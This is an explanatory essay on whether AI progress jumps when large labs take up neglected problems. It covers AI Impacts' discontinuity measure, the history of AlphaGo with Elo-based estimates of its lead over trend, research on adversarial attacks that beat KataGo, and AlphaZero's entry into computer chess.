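# When large AI labs took up neglected problems: Go, protein structure, poker and StarCraft

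## What counts as a plateau, a jump and a neglected problem

Between 2015 and 2020, purpose-built AI systems made sudden gains on problems where computers had improved slowly or where few people worked. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, built three of the best known: AlphaGo for the board game Go, AlphaFold for predicting the shapes of proteins, and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. In the same years, programs from two university groups beat professional poker players. People who forecast AI progress keep returning to these cases because they seem to show whether to expect a sudden gain when a large lab takes up a problem that has seen little progress because few people have worked on it.

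A large lab here means an AI research organisation with the staff and computing power of a company, such as DeepMind, OpenAI or Facebook AI Research. It enters a problem when it assigns a dedicated team to it. If entry tends to bring sudden gains, slow past progress on a neglected problem is poor evidence of how slow progress would be once a large lab took it up.

None of these systems used a language model, a kind of AI trained on text. Forecasters still cite them because most of the problems had a public record of earlier results to compare the gains against, and because they want to know what concentrated effort does to a neglected problem, whatever kind of system it produces.

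### Measuring a jump in years

"Sudden" needs a unit. The one in common use comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which a small research group searched the history of technology for abrupt gains in such things as ship size, bridge spans and explosives. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity, or jump, as progress far above what one would have expected by extending the past trend, and sizes it by how many years early the progress came:

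size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development has since taken it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. In other words, the old trend would have put the measure at 610 today, and it would have taken another 95 years to reach 800.

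AI Impacts counts a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large, so this example just misses the upper class. The group also asks whether a jump is "robust", meaning that the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend. That is a researcher's judgment, with no formula behind it. If the earlier points are sparse or scattered, a new one that lands far above the best-guess line is not very surprising, however many years the arithmetic assigns to it. (Robust jumps of a century or more turned up, but in trends that the group had picked for looking jumpy.)

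In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a point also needs at least two earlier points to count as a jump, since otherwise it has no trend to depart from. This requirement matters especially for neglected problems. Few people work on them and publish results, so the trend is often a line through two or three points.

### The same data, different answers

The formula's result depends mostly on the earlier rate, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the best score on a test was 10 in 1980, 20 in 1990, 40 in 2000 and 80 in 2010, and a new system then scored 160 in 2012.

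| How one reads the earlier trend | Progress the new score represents | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line since 1980 (2.33 points a year) | 34 years | 32 years |
| Straight line since 2000 (4 points a year) | 20 years | 18 years |
| Doubling every ten years since 1980 | 10 years | 8 years |

The new system is a moderate jump by AI Impacts' thresholds when measured against either straight line, but no jump when measured against the doubling curve. The doubling curve is the easy choice here because it fits the series perfectly. Real series rarely fit a curve this well, so the choice is usually harder.

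It is hard to choose the right trend for judging the SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the 1850s. Using the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in for ships in general, AI Impacts puts the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, one that multiplies by the same factor each year. But warship size had been growing faster than exponentially, closer to a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a definite date. On that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. The number of trend lines can also change the result. Land speed records contain four jumps of more than ten years if each period has its own straight line, but none if one line covers all the records.

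Researchers at AI Impacts treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, lean towards exponential in doubtful cases, and wait for a third point before accepting that a new, faster trend has begun. These conventions are sensible, but the numbers depend on them.

Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given amount of explosive power. Similarly, one can judge a game program by its rating, by the strongest human it has beaten, or by how well it plays with a fixed amount of computation. The claim that an advance "came ten years early" is therefore incomplete without the measure, the shape of the curve and the starting year.

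### Flat trends and slow trends

A plateau is a period of years in which the best result on a measure barely improves. A measure that rises by 2 units a year is not on a plateau, even if that is slow. The difference matters because the formula divides by the earlier rate, which gives a meaningful answer when the trend is slow but steady. When the trend is flat, the rate is zero and any improvement counts as infinitely many years of progress.

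*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an AI Impacts essay on whether human-level AI will arrive abruptly, measures a jump against the progress that came before it. The essay concedes that this measure is unhelpful where progress was previously flat, and it sets such cases aside. Its example is the number of scooters of a certain brand, which went from zero to one on the first day of production. By this measure, this uninteresting change was infinitely more progress than in all of earlier history.

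A jump is harder to measure when it follows a plateau in the middle of a series. For example, a score might climb by 2 points a year for twenty years, stay at 40 for another twenty, and then leap to 82 in year 41. If we plot only the records, the last point before the leap is the 40 from year 20. At the earlier rate, the 42-point gain is 21 years of progress in 21 years, so the jump is zero. AI Impacts accepts that its method finds no discontinuity when a long stall ends and only the missed progress arrives. If we plot the flat yearly results too, the last point is the 40 from year 40, the average rate since the start is 1 point a year, and the jump is 41 years. If we measure the rate over the flat stretch alone, it is zero and the jump is infinite. Because the same leap can give all three answers, it seems best to report the length of the stall and the size of the gain separately, and to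 be wary of any single figure for a jump off a plateau.

The cause of a plateau matters as much as its length. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results on 3,765 benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing AI systems, in image and language processing. They give three possible causes of a plateau: techniques have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the test, or scores have reached the highest level the test allows. Only a loss of interest is neglect. If techniques have stalled while many people keep trying, the problem is hard, and if scores have reached the maximum, they can't improve any further.

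One often cannot tell these apart from the curve alone. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) offer a partial test for language model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They check whether the gap between the best and fifth-best scores exceeds what chance would produce on a benchmark of that size. If it does not, the leading systems are indistinguishable, and they call the benchmark saturated if the scores are near its ceiling or stagnated if they are lower. Stagnation leaves room for later gains, which sometimes come from a new kind of model. But the test compares systems at one moment, so it cannot show whether researchers are stuck or have stopped working on the problem.

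Gains after a flat stretch are fairly common. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves by shape and found that 241 looked most like stagnation followed by a burst, 460 like continuous growth, and 378 like an early rise that levelled off. They sorted by shape alone, so the counts don't show how many years the flat stretches lasted. They also left out every curve with fewer than five record-setting results or less than a year of history, which will have removed many of the tests that hardly anyone attempted. Only 51% of the benchmarks in the whole collection had results from three or more different dates.

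### Three kinds of neglect

People call a problem neglected for at least three different reasons, and a large lab's arrival would do different things in each case.

A problem can be neglected because too few people work on it or because they lack money or computing power. If only a handful of academics and hobbyists work on it in their spare time, nobody has tried many of the obvious improvements, and almost any competent full-time team should find some quickly. When money or computing power is short, many able people can work on the problem for years without being able to run the large experiment that would settle what works. In that case, the gain should depend on the spending, and a rival with the same budget should be able to match it.

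A method can also be neglected within a crowded, well-funded field. It may go almost untried because early attempts failed, or because the people who understand it work on something else. A small group could then produce the jump by itself, and the lab's size would have little to do with it.

The three often occur together, which makes it hard to say afterwards which of them mattered. Whether a problem counts as neglected also depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people may write programs for a particular game while thousands improve the general techniques that such a program could use. The problem is neglected if one counts only the people working on the game, but far from neglected if one includes those working on the techniques.

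There is a theoretical reason to expect jumps on neglected problems. AI Impacts asks the reader to imagine that guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gun makers would then pour money into reaching that speed, until the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Bullet speed might jump without a similar jump in value for money. AI Impacts presents this as theory and leaves open how well the evidence supports it. But the mechanism relies on effort following reward. On a neglected problem it hasn't, either because the reward was small or because nobody saw it, so easy improvements are still available.

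The same essay cautions against reading much into such jumps and excludes measures that nobody is trying to do well on. Its example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise sharply if one rich person took an interest, without any change in the underlying technology. Go, poker and protein structure were less neglected than that, since capable people had worked on all of them, but they had no industry racing to the next threshold, as guns did. The more neglected they were, the less we can learn from them about other problems.

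### Neural networks, self-play and search

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term narrow AI for a system that performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. The systems in these cases were narrow in that sense, and most combined a few common ingredients.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units arranged in layers. Numbers attached to the connections determine what the network does with an input. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) calls the learned numbers parameters, and calls those that set how strongly one input counts against another weights. Training sets these numbers automatically. The network receives an example and produces an answer, and a procedure then adjusts the weights so that the answer would have been slightly better. After millions of these adjustments,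 the network may do well on examples that were not in its training data. For a board game, an example might be a position from an expert's game, and the right answer would be the move the expert played.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of right answers. The system acts, receives a good or bad score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In a game, the reward can be winning. In self-play, the system learns by playing against copies of itself. This removes the need for human examples and keeps the opponent at roughly the right strength, because the opponent improves whenever the system does. Self-play needs a game, or something a computer can simulate with as little computation as a game.

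Tree search is older than any of this work. A program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, then picks the move whose branches turn out best. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead gives 810,000 sequences, so the program has to ignore most branches and guess the value of positions long before the game ends. Both tasks take judgment, which a trained neural network can supply.

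All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Researchers usually count it in floating point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A system can use compute for training beforehand, or during a game to search further before each move. A jump may therefore come partly from better ideas and partly from a larger computer, so a fair comparison with earlier programs has to account for the hardware.

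### Elo ratings

For games such as chess and Go, the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who worked out the mathematics for chess. Only the gap between two ratings carries meaning. If a player is d points above the opponent, the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points makes the exponent −0.5 and the expected score 0.76. Over 100 games that is 76 points, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. A lead of 400 points raises the expected score to 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

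Under the rating formula, steady improvement can look like a jump followed by a plateau when it is measured by expected score. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its expected score against that opponent goes from 0.50 to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.97.

Ratings also drift. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) refers to an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments in which results did not match the expected scores in the official table of FIDE, the international chess federation. FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 to bring results and expected scores back into line. The same rating may mean different things in different pools of players or different decades. If a program wins every game it plays, its results set no upper limit on its rating and show only that it is probably much stronger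 than its opponents.

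## Go: AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The rules are simple, but the game is very hard to search. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn in a game of about 150 moves, while a chess player has about 35 in a game of about 80. It is also hard to tell who is winning halfway through, because much of the territory still depends on unfinished fights.

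Beginners start at a rank of about 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu. The amateur dan grades, from 1 to about 7, come next, followed by the professional dan grades, from 1 to 9. When the players are unequal, the weaker one may begin with several free stones on the board. An amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, so people who followed Go programs usually measured progress in stones.

### Programs before AlphaGo

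A few amateurs wrote the early Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which draws on public games between people and leading programs. From about 1990 more programmers worked on Go full time, but their programs remained weak. At the end of 1997, three young Taiwanese players training to become professionals each gave an 11-stone handicap to Handtalk, then the world's leading program. Two lost and one won, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, well below a strong amateur.

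Chess programs could use faster computers to look further ahead, but from about 2000 to 2006 Go programs no longer gained much from the extra speed, because they were so poor at judging the positions they reached.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, got around this problem. To judge a position, the program plays many trial games, called rollouts, from that position to the end with fast, partly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. It then runs more rollouts for the moves that have done well so far. More rollouts give a better estimate, and many processors can share the work, so computing power became useful again.

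Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that better hardware could account for around half of this. Progress was uneven. The Ing Cup, a competition for Go programs, offered prizes for beating talented young players at smaller and smaller handicaps. The record fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not change during another three-year period. From 2009 to 2013, a program called Zen improved by close to one dan a year on KGS, an online Go server.

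Very few people produced this progress. According to Grace, individuals or pairs developed Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi and several other well-known programs, and university groups developed most of the rest. Go was a famous challenge in AI, but no large lab had a team dedicated to it.

By 2011 Zen had reached 5 dan, which made it stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists. Progress then slowed, and in 2015 the best commercial programs ranked no higher than 6 dan. The gain was so small that someone who looked only at those years could easily have thought Go programs were stuck.

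Forecasts of when programs would beat top professionals varied widely. In *Wired* in 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, estimated that it would take about ten years. Early in 2015, Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted superhuman Go within five years at most. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend line and found that it would cross the best human level in four years. That was only a year or two too early, though the later slowdown would probably have led Yamashita to push the date back.

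Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who compared these forecasts in early 2016, knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go. The common claim that AlphaGo came a decade earlier than experts expected therefore rests on a few remarks, of which Coulom's became the best known. Brundage also relayed a report from Alex Champandard, a game AI specialist, about a gathering of such specialists roughly a year before the first AlphaGo match. Most of them agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They seem to have recognized that the trend reflected how little anyone was spending on the problem.

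### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on Go, apparently far more than had worked on any earlier program. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the program they built, AlphaGo. AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates who will win.

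The team first trained a policy network to imitate people. It had 13 layers and learned from nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games by KGS players of 6 dan or above. The network gave every legal move a probability, and training raised the probability of the move the human had chosen. On positions it had not seen, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups. The team also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts, which matched the human's move 24% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

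A copy of the policy network then improved through self-play, with winning as the reward. It played about 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself in one day, using 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that can do many simple calculations at once. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 rollouts per move. The previous best network, which some of the same researchers had built, had won 11% against Pachi.

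The value network predicted the winner from a single position. When trained on human games, it memorised them instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took only one position from each. The resulting network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the strong self-play policy and needed 15,000 times less computation.

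During a game, AlphaGo used all of these parts to build a tree of possible continuations. It repeated four steps until its time ran out:

1. From the current position, follow the moves with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier trials through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
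2. On reaching a new position, run the policy network once to get a probability for each move from there.
3. Score the position as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout to the end of the game, and λ is 0.5, so that both count equally.
4. Add V to the averages of all the moves that led to the position.

AlphaGo then played the move it had tried most often. The bonus made it explore promising moves first without getting stuck on them. For example, the bonus for a move with a probability of 0.40 starts out proportional to 0.40. After nine tries it is proportional to 0.04, so it is smaller than the bonus for an untried move with a probability of 0.05. The search then turns to the untried move unless the first one has clearly produced better results.

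Unexpectedly, the policy network that imitated humans worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play version, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. The self-play version was still the better basis for the value network.

Silver and colleagues also measured what each part contributed. On a single machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. It dropped to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without rollouts, and to 2,077 without the policy network. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517. This was above Pachi at 1,298 but well below Crazy Stone at 1,929, so search was still necessary even with neural networks.

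### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion, and won the formal match 5–0. Fan Hui won two of five informal games, which had shorter time limits. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. For this match AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. It had larger networks, and its value network learned from games that the complete program had played against itself, instead of games between policy networks. It ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks.

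AlphaGo Zero, the next major version, discarded most of the human knowledge used in AlphaGo. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its training started from random play and used no human games. Its inputs were the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was, without the hand-made tactical features of earlier versions. A single network proposed moves and predicted the winner, and the program no longer used rollouts.

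The most important change was to put tree search inside the training process. In each self-play position, the program ran a search with its current network. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so it could act as the network's teacher. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is +1 or −1 depending on who won the game, and v is the network's prediction, so the first term shrinks as the prediction improves. The second term sums over all moves, where p is the network's probability for each move and π is the search's probability. This term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. A better network made the next round of searches stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

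After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 TPUs while its opponent used 48. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself. The training was short because DeepMind could run many games at once. At 0.4 seconds per move and about 150 moves per game, one machine playing them in sequence would have needed more than nine years.

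Better network design also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The team trained several designs on the same data and compared them. Residual networks, which researchers not working on Go had developed for image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points over the older type, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

Before AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind built AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games and kept some hand-made features. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that it also defeated Ke Jie, the world number one.

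The Ke Jie match in May 2017 had only three games. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that the result does not by itself prove that the program was better overall. But AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against Master. If Master would have won even slightly more than 11% of games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should have won more than half against him. Grace therefore dates superhuman Go to 2017, about thirty years after programs passed the level of a human beginner.

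### Hardware, data and effort

Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage argued that AlphaGo's first victory was less sudden than it looked. DeepMind had used more hardware, more training data and more people than earlier projects, and Brundage thought one should adjust for all three before calling the result a break in the trend.

Hardware had a large effect on AlphaGo's strength. It rated about 2,200 with a single GPU and 3,168 with 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs. Brundage noted that the same algorithm ranged from amateur to professional level across these setups. In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on 8, so it was unclear how far ahead AlphaGo would have been on equal hardware.

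By DeepMind's own figures, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181 when it ran on 48 CPUs and one GPU with 2 seconds per move, about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which had 5 seconds per move. DeepMind treats 230 points as roughly one amateur grade, so on fairly similar hardware AlphaGo was about one grade ahead of Crazy Stone. The version that played Fan Hui was more than five grades ahead.

DeepMind seems to have needed both the hardware and a program able to exploit it, because the older programs could not have used the same hardware nearly as well. Grace's 2013 data suggest a gain of roughly 100 Elo points for each doubling of computation, and less as a program gets stronger. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,202 is just over five doublings. Even at the full 100 points each, Crazy Stone would have gained only about 520 points and remained almost 700 behind AlphaGo. This estimate favors Crazy Stone by ignoring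 the diminishing gains, though it also leaves out AlphaGo's GPUs.

Brundage said that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo owed to its collection of human games until DeepMind trained a version without them. That version, AlphaGo Zero, was much stronger. The same study also trained a network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network could beat it after less than a day of training.

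Brundage thought it unsurprising that a large team of experts made faster progress than one or two people. AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, and possibly not ahead at all of a trend adjusted for the extra resources. This adjustment is sensible for judging how good DeepMind's ideas were, but less helpful for studying what happens when a large lab takes up a neglected problem, because the lab contributes staff and hardware, and adjusting for them removes much of the effect being studied.

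A better reason to reduce the estimate is that other programs were improving too. According to computer-go.info, programmers began to consider deep neural networks for Go late in 2014. One or two researchers at Facebook built darkforest, whose best version reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three grades higher than a few months before. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks.

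DeepMind's tournament included neither program. If the new Zen was one grade stronger than the old one, it had closed a little under a fifth of the gap to the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. So even without DeepMind, neural networks would have lifted Go programs above their recent trend, though probably more slowly. Facebook was also a large lab, but with so few people working on Go, it produced a good program and no comparable jump in strength.

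### How many years early?

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the most explicit estimate of the jump in a 2021 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects much more abrupt AI progress than Christiano does. Christiano first measured the jump in stones. The best programs of 2012 were at 4 or 5 dan and had been gaining about a stone a year. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, and AlphaGo Zero added about eight more. After subtracting about three stones to account for computing power, Christiano estimated that the jump had put Go programs five or six years ahead of schedule.

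Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit, and asked what a chart of chess progress would look like if it measured handicaps in pawns. Professional grades are close together in stones but may be far apart in Elo. Someone who chooses a measure after the event may, even unintentionally, choose one that makes the jump disappear. He also doubted that the 2012 programs had earned their 5-dan ranks under normal playing conditions.

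The worry about stones has some support. Computer-go.info counts each professional grade as a third of a stone on its charts, which puts a 2-dan professional only two-thirds of a stone above a 6-dan amateur. In DeepMind's tournament, Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, was rated 2,908, and Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan online, was rated 1,929. At the amateur rate of 230 points per stone, that gap of nearly 1,000 points equals more than four stones.

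Christiano replied that "stone" was only shorthand for a fixed number of Elo points, and that the chart of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo, so nobody had picked it with hindsight. But Christiano also redid the calculation directly in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above what Christiano took to be the 2012 programs, and the earlier rate was about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

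16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead

(Christiano calls the program AlphaZero, which is the name of a later system that also played chess, but the rating comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper.)

Christiano then reduced the estimate for two reasons. At least two years of the gain came from more computing power during play, and the ratings probably exaggerate the gaps between the strongest programs. The ratings depend heavily on games between versions of AlphaGo, and a program may learn to beat similar programs without improving as much against other opponents. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this bias and included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to keep the scale realistic. The reductions left seven to nine years, which Christiano later raised to about ten as a best overall guess, without giving a calculation for the increase. This is roughly double the first estimate in stones, so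 Yudkowsky was right that the unit mattered.

The starting point is also wrong. The program about 3,200 points below AlphaGo Zero is the 2015 edition of Crazy Stone, which DeepMind tested for the first AlphaGo paper. AlphaGo Zero came only two years later, so the jump before deductions is 14 years instead of 11. The same deductions would leave 10 to 12 years, which happens to fit Christiano's final guess.

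The table shows the results of this corrected calculation for each version, using the ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Nothing is deducted for hardware or for bias in the ratings.

| Version | Main result | Hardware when rated | Elo | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 8 |
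| AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 14 |

The two versions that made AlphaGo famous fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump, even before any deductions. Only the 2017 versions pass it. By that measure, DeepMind's first success departed less from the trend than its team's work over the next two years. This may be partly because the first version was a prototype, and DeepMind already had the people and computers to improve it.

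The size of the lead in years still depends on the assumed rate of earlier progress. At one stone a year and 230 points per stone, AlphaGo Zero's lead is 12 years instead of 14. If we used only the slow period from 2011 to 2015, when Zen gained about one grade, the lead would be more than fifty years. The long-run rate seems the better choice, because four years of rounded ranks on changing hardware are weak evidence of a new trend. The jump was therefore probably equal to about a decade of earlier progress, which is large for a field that had been improving by a stone a year but much smaller than the century-sized jumps in some other technologies.

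### Open copies and their blind spots

Other groups soon reproduced DeepMind's method in open programs such as ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. KataGo, which appeared in 2019, became the strongest open-source Go program, and many amateurs and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. Volunteers still help to train it by donating spare GPU time, and it continues to improve, according to its release notes from May 2026.

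Training a very strong program also takes less compute than it once did. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new one from self-play in 563 GPU-days, or about nine days on 64 GPUs. With plenty of time to search, it played at the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The work was much easier for these researchers than for DeepMind's first team because they could follow KataGo's recipe and use faster chips than DeepMind had in 2015. Still, their result suggests that after 2017 a strong Go program no longer required a large lab's budget.

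These programs can lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes one such opponent, which trained by repeatedly playing a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network to predict its replies. It won 97% of its games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, many times more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans.

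Human amateurs can beat the attacker, but it wins against KataGo by leading the program to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo overestimates how safe such a group is and lets the attacker capture it. People can learn to use the same trick, which also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs. KataGo had been in wide public use for about three years, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

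The earlier Elo figures reflect the programs' results against opponents that nearly all tried to win by playing good Go. The programs are far stronger than any human against such opponents, but an opponent that looks for their mistakes can beat them in ways that a human beginner could learn to avoid. The jump of about a decade was therefore in typical play, and worst-case play did not improve by a similar amount.

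Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix the weakness, and new attackers beat all of them. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of self-play games from positions that contained the dangerous rings. This stopped the original attacker completely, but after the researchers retrained it, it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Sixteen times as much search cut that to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that led the work. KataGo's developer then added the newly found positions to the training, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at that higher level of search.

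They also beat the December version with a different trick, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated over nine rounds between training an attacker and training the defender to resist it. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds almost every time. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against it when it searched 512 positions per move, even though the attacker's training used less than 5% as much computation as the defender's. More search did help the defender against this attacker, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move. But the attacker from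 the last round still won 42% at 65,536.

The third defence was a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type, a convolutional network, might use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and so fail on large rings. The program that took 563 GPU-days to train tested this idea. It used a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, and it lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

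The researchers think the remaining likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter a strategy that neither side would choose, so it wouldn't learn to counter it. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks or a varied population of opponents. The first would require a way to find attacks with less computation, because training the attackers in their arms race took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

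## Chess: AlphaZero in a field that was not neglected

AlphaGo put Go programs about a decade ahead of their trend, in a game few people had worked on. Chess is a useful comparison because DeepMind applied nearly the same method to it in 2017, after programmers had competed for decades to build the best chess program, or engine. If neglect explains much of the jump in Go, the jump in chess should have been smaller.

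### The engine record since 1984

The best long record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played engines against one another on standard hardware and published their Elo ratings until 2023. Its top engine was rated 1,631 at the end of 1984 and 3,366 at the end of 2016, an average gain of 54 points a year. Better programs and faster computers both contributed, since the association occasionally moved to newer machines.

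AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the trend as a straight line and reports no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest was four years, in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2,935 to 3,238. The rate until then had been about 57 points a year, so 303 points amounted to more than five years of progress in one:

303 ÷ 57 − 1 ≈ 4.3 years

Some of that gain came from hardware. The association began using a faster computer at about the same time as it added a new engine, Deep Rybka 3. According to Grace's 2013 study, which AI Impacts quotes, the average engine on the list gained 120 points at that point. Two other rating lists that had kept their hardware showed a smaller but still large jump. The top Swedish rating then hardly moved for five years. By the end of 2013 it was 3,241, slightly below where the old rate of improvement would have put it.

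The list covers engines for ordinary computers. It leaves out Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. The smooth record up to 2018 therefore describes AlphaZero's competitors, and AlphaZero's strength has to be estimated from its matches.

Volunteers improve Stockfish, the open-source engine that AlphaZero played, by proposing small changes and testing them in huge numbers of games on donated computers. In January 2020 Stockfish's developers reported hundreds of improvements since the previous version. At one point in the preceding year, the testing system had 17,466 processor cores connected and was playing 25,600 games a minute.

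### How AlphaZero differed from other engines

In 2017 Stockfish evaluated positions with a handwritten formula that added up features such as the pieces on each side, king safety and pawn structure, each multiplied by a carefully tuned weight. It searched with alpha-beta, a form of tree search that skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. For example, if one of the opponent's replies already makes a move worse than an alternative, the engine does not need to examine the other replies.

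In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the handcrafted evaluation and alpha-beta search of conventional chess engines. Their program, AlphaZero, used a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead. It learned by AlphaGo Zero's method, with a few changes. The network predicted the expected score instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. The team also stopped using rotated and reflected boards as extra training data, which works in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

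AlphaZero's network was slow, so it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. A network also misjudges some positions badly, and alpha-beta search tends to carry the worst of these errors back to the choice of move because it follows the line that looks best. AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues suggest that this helped their combination of network and search succeed.

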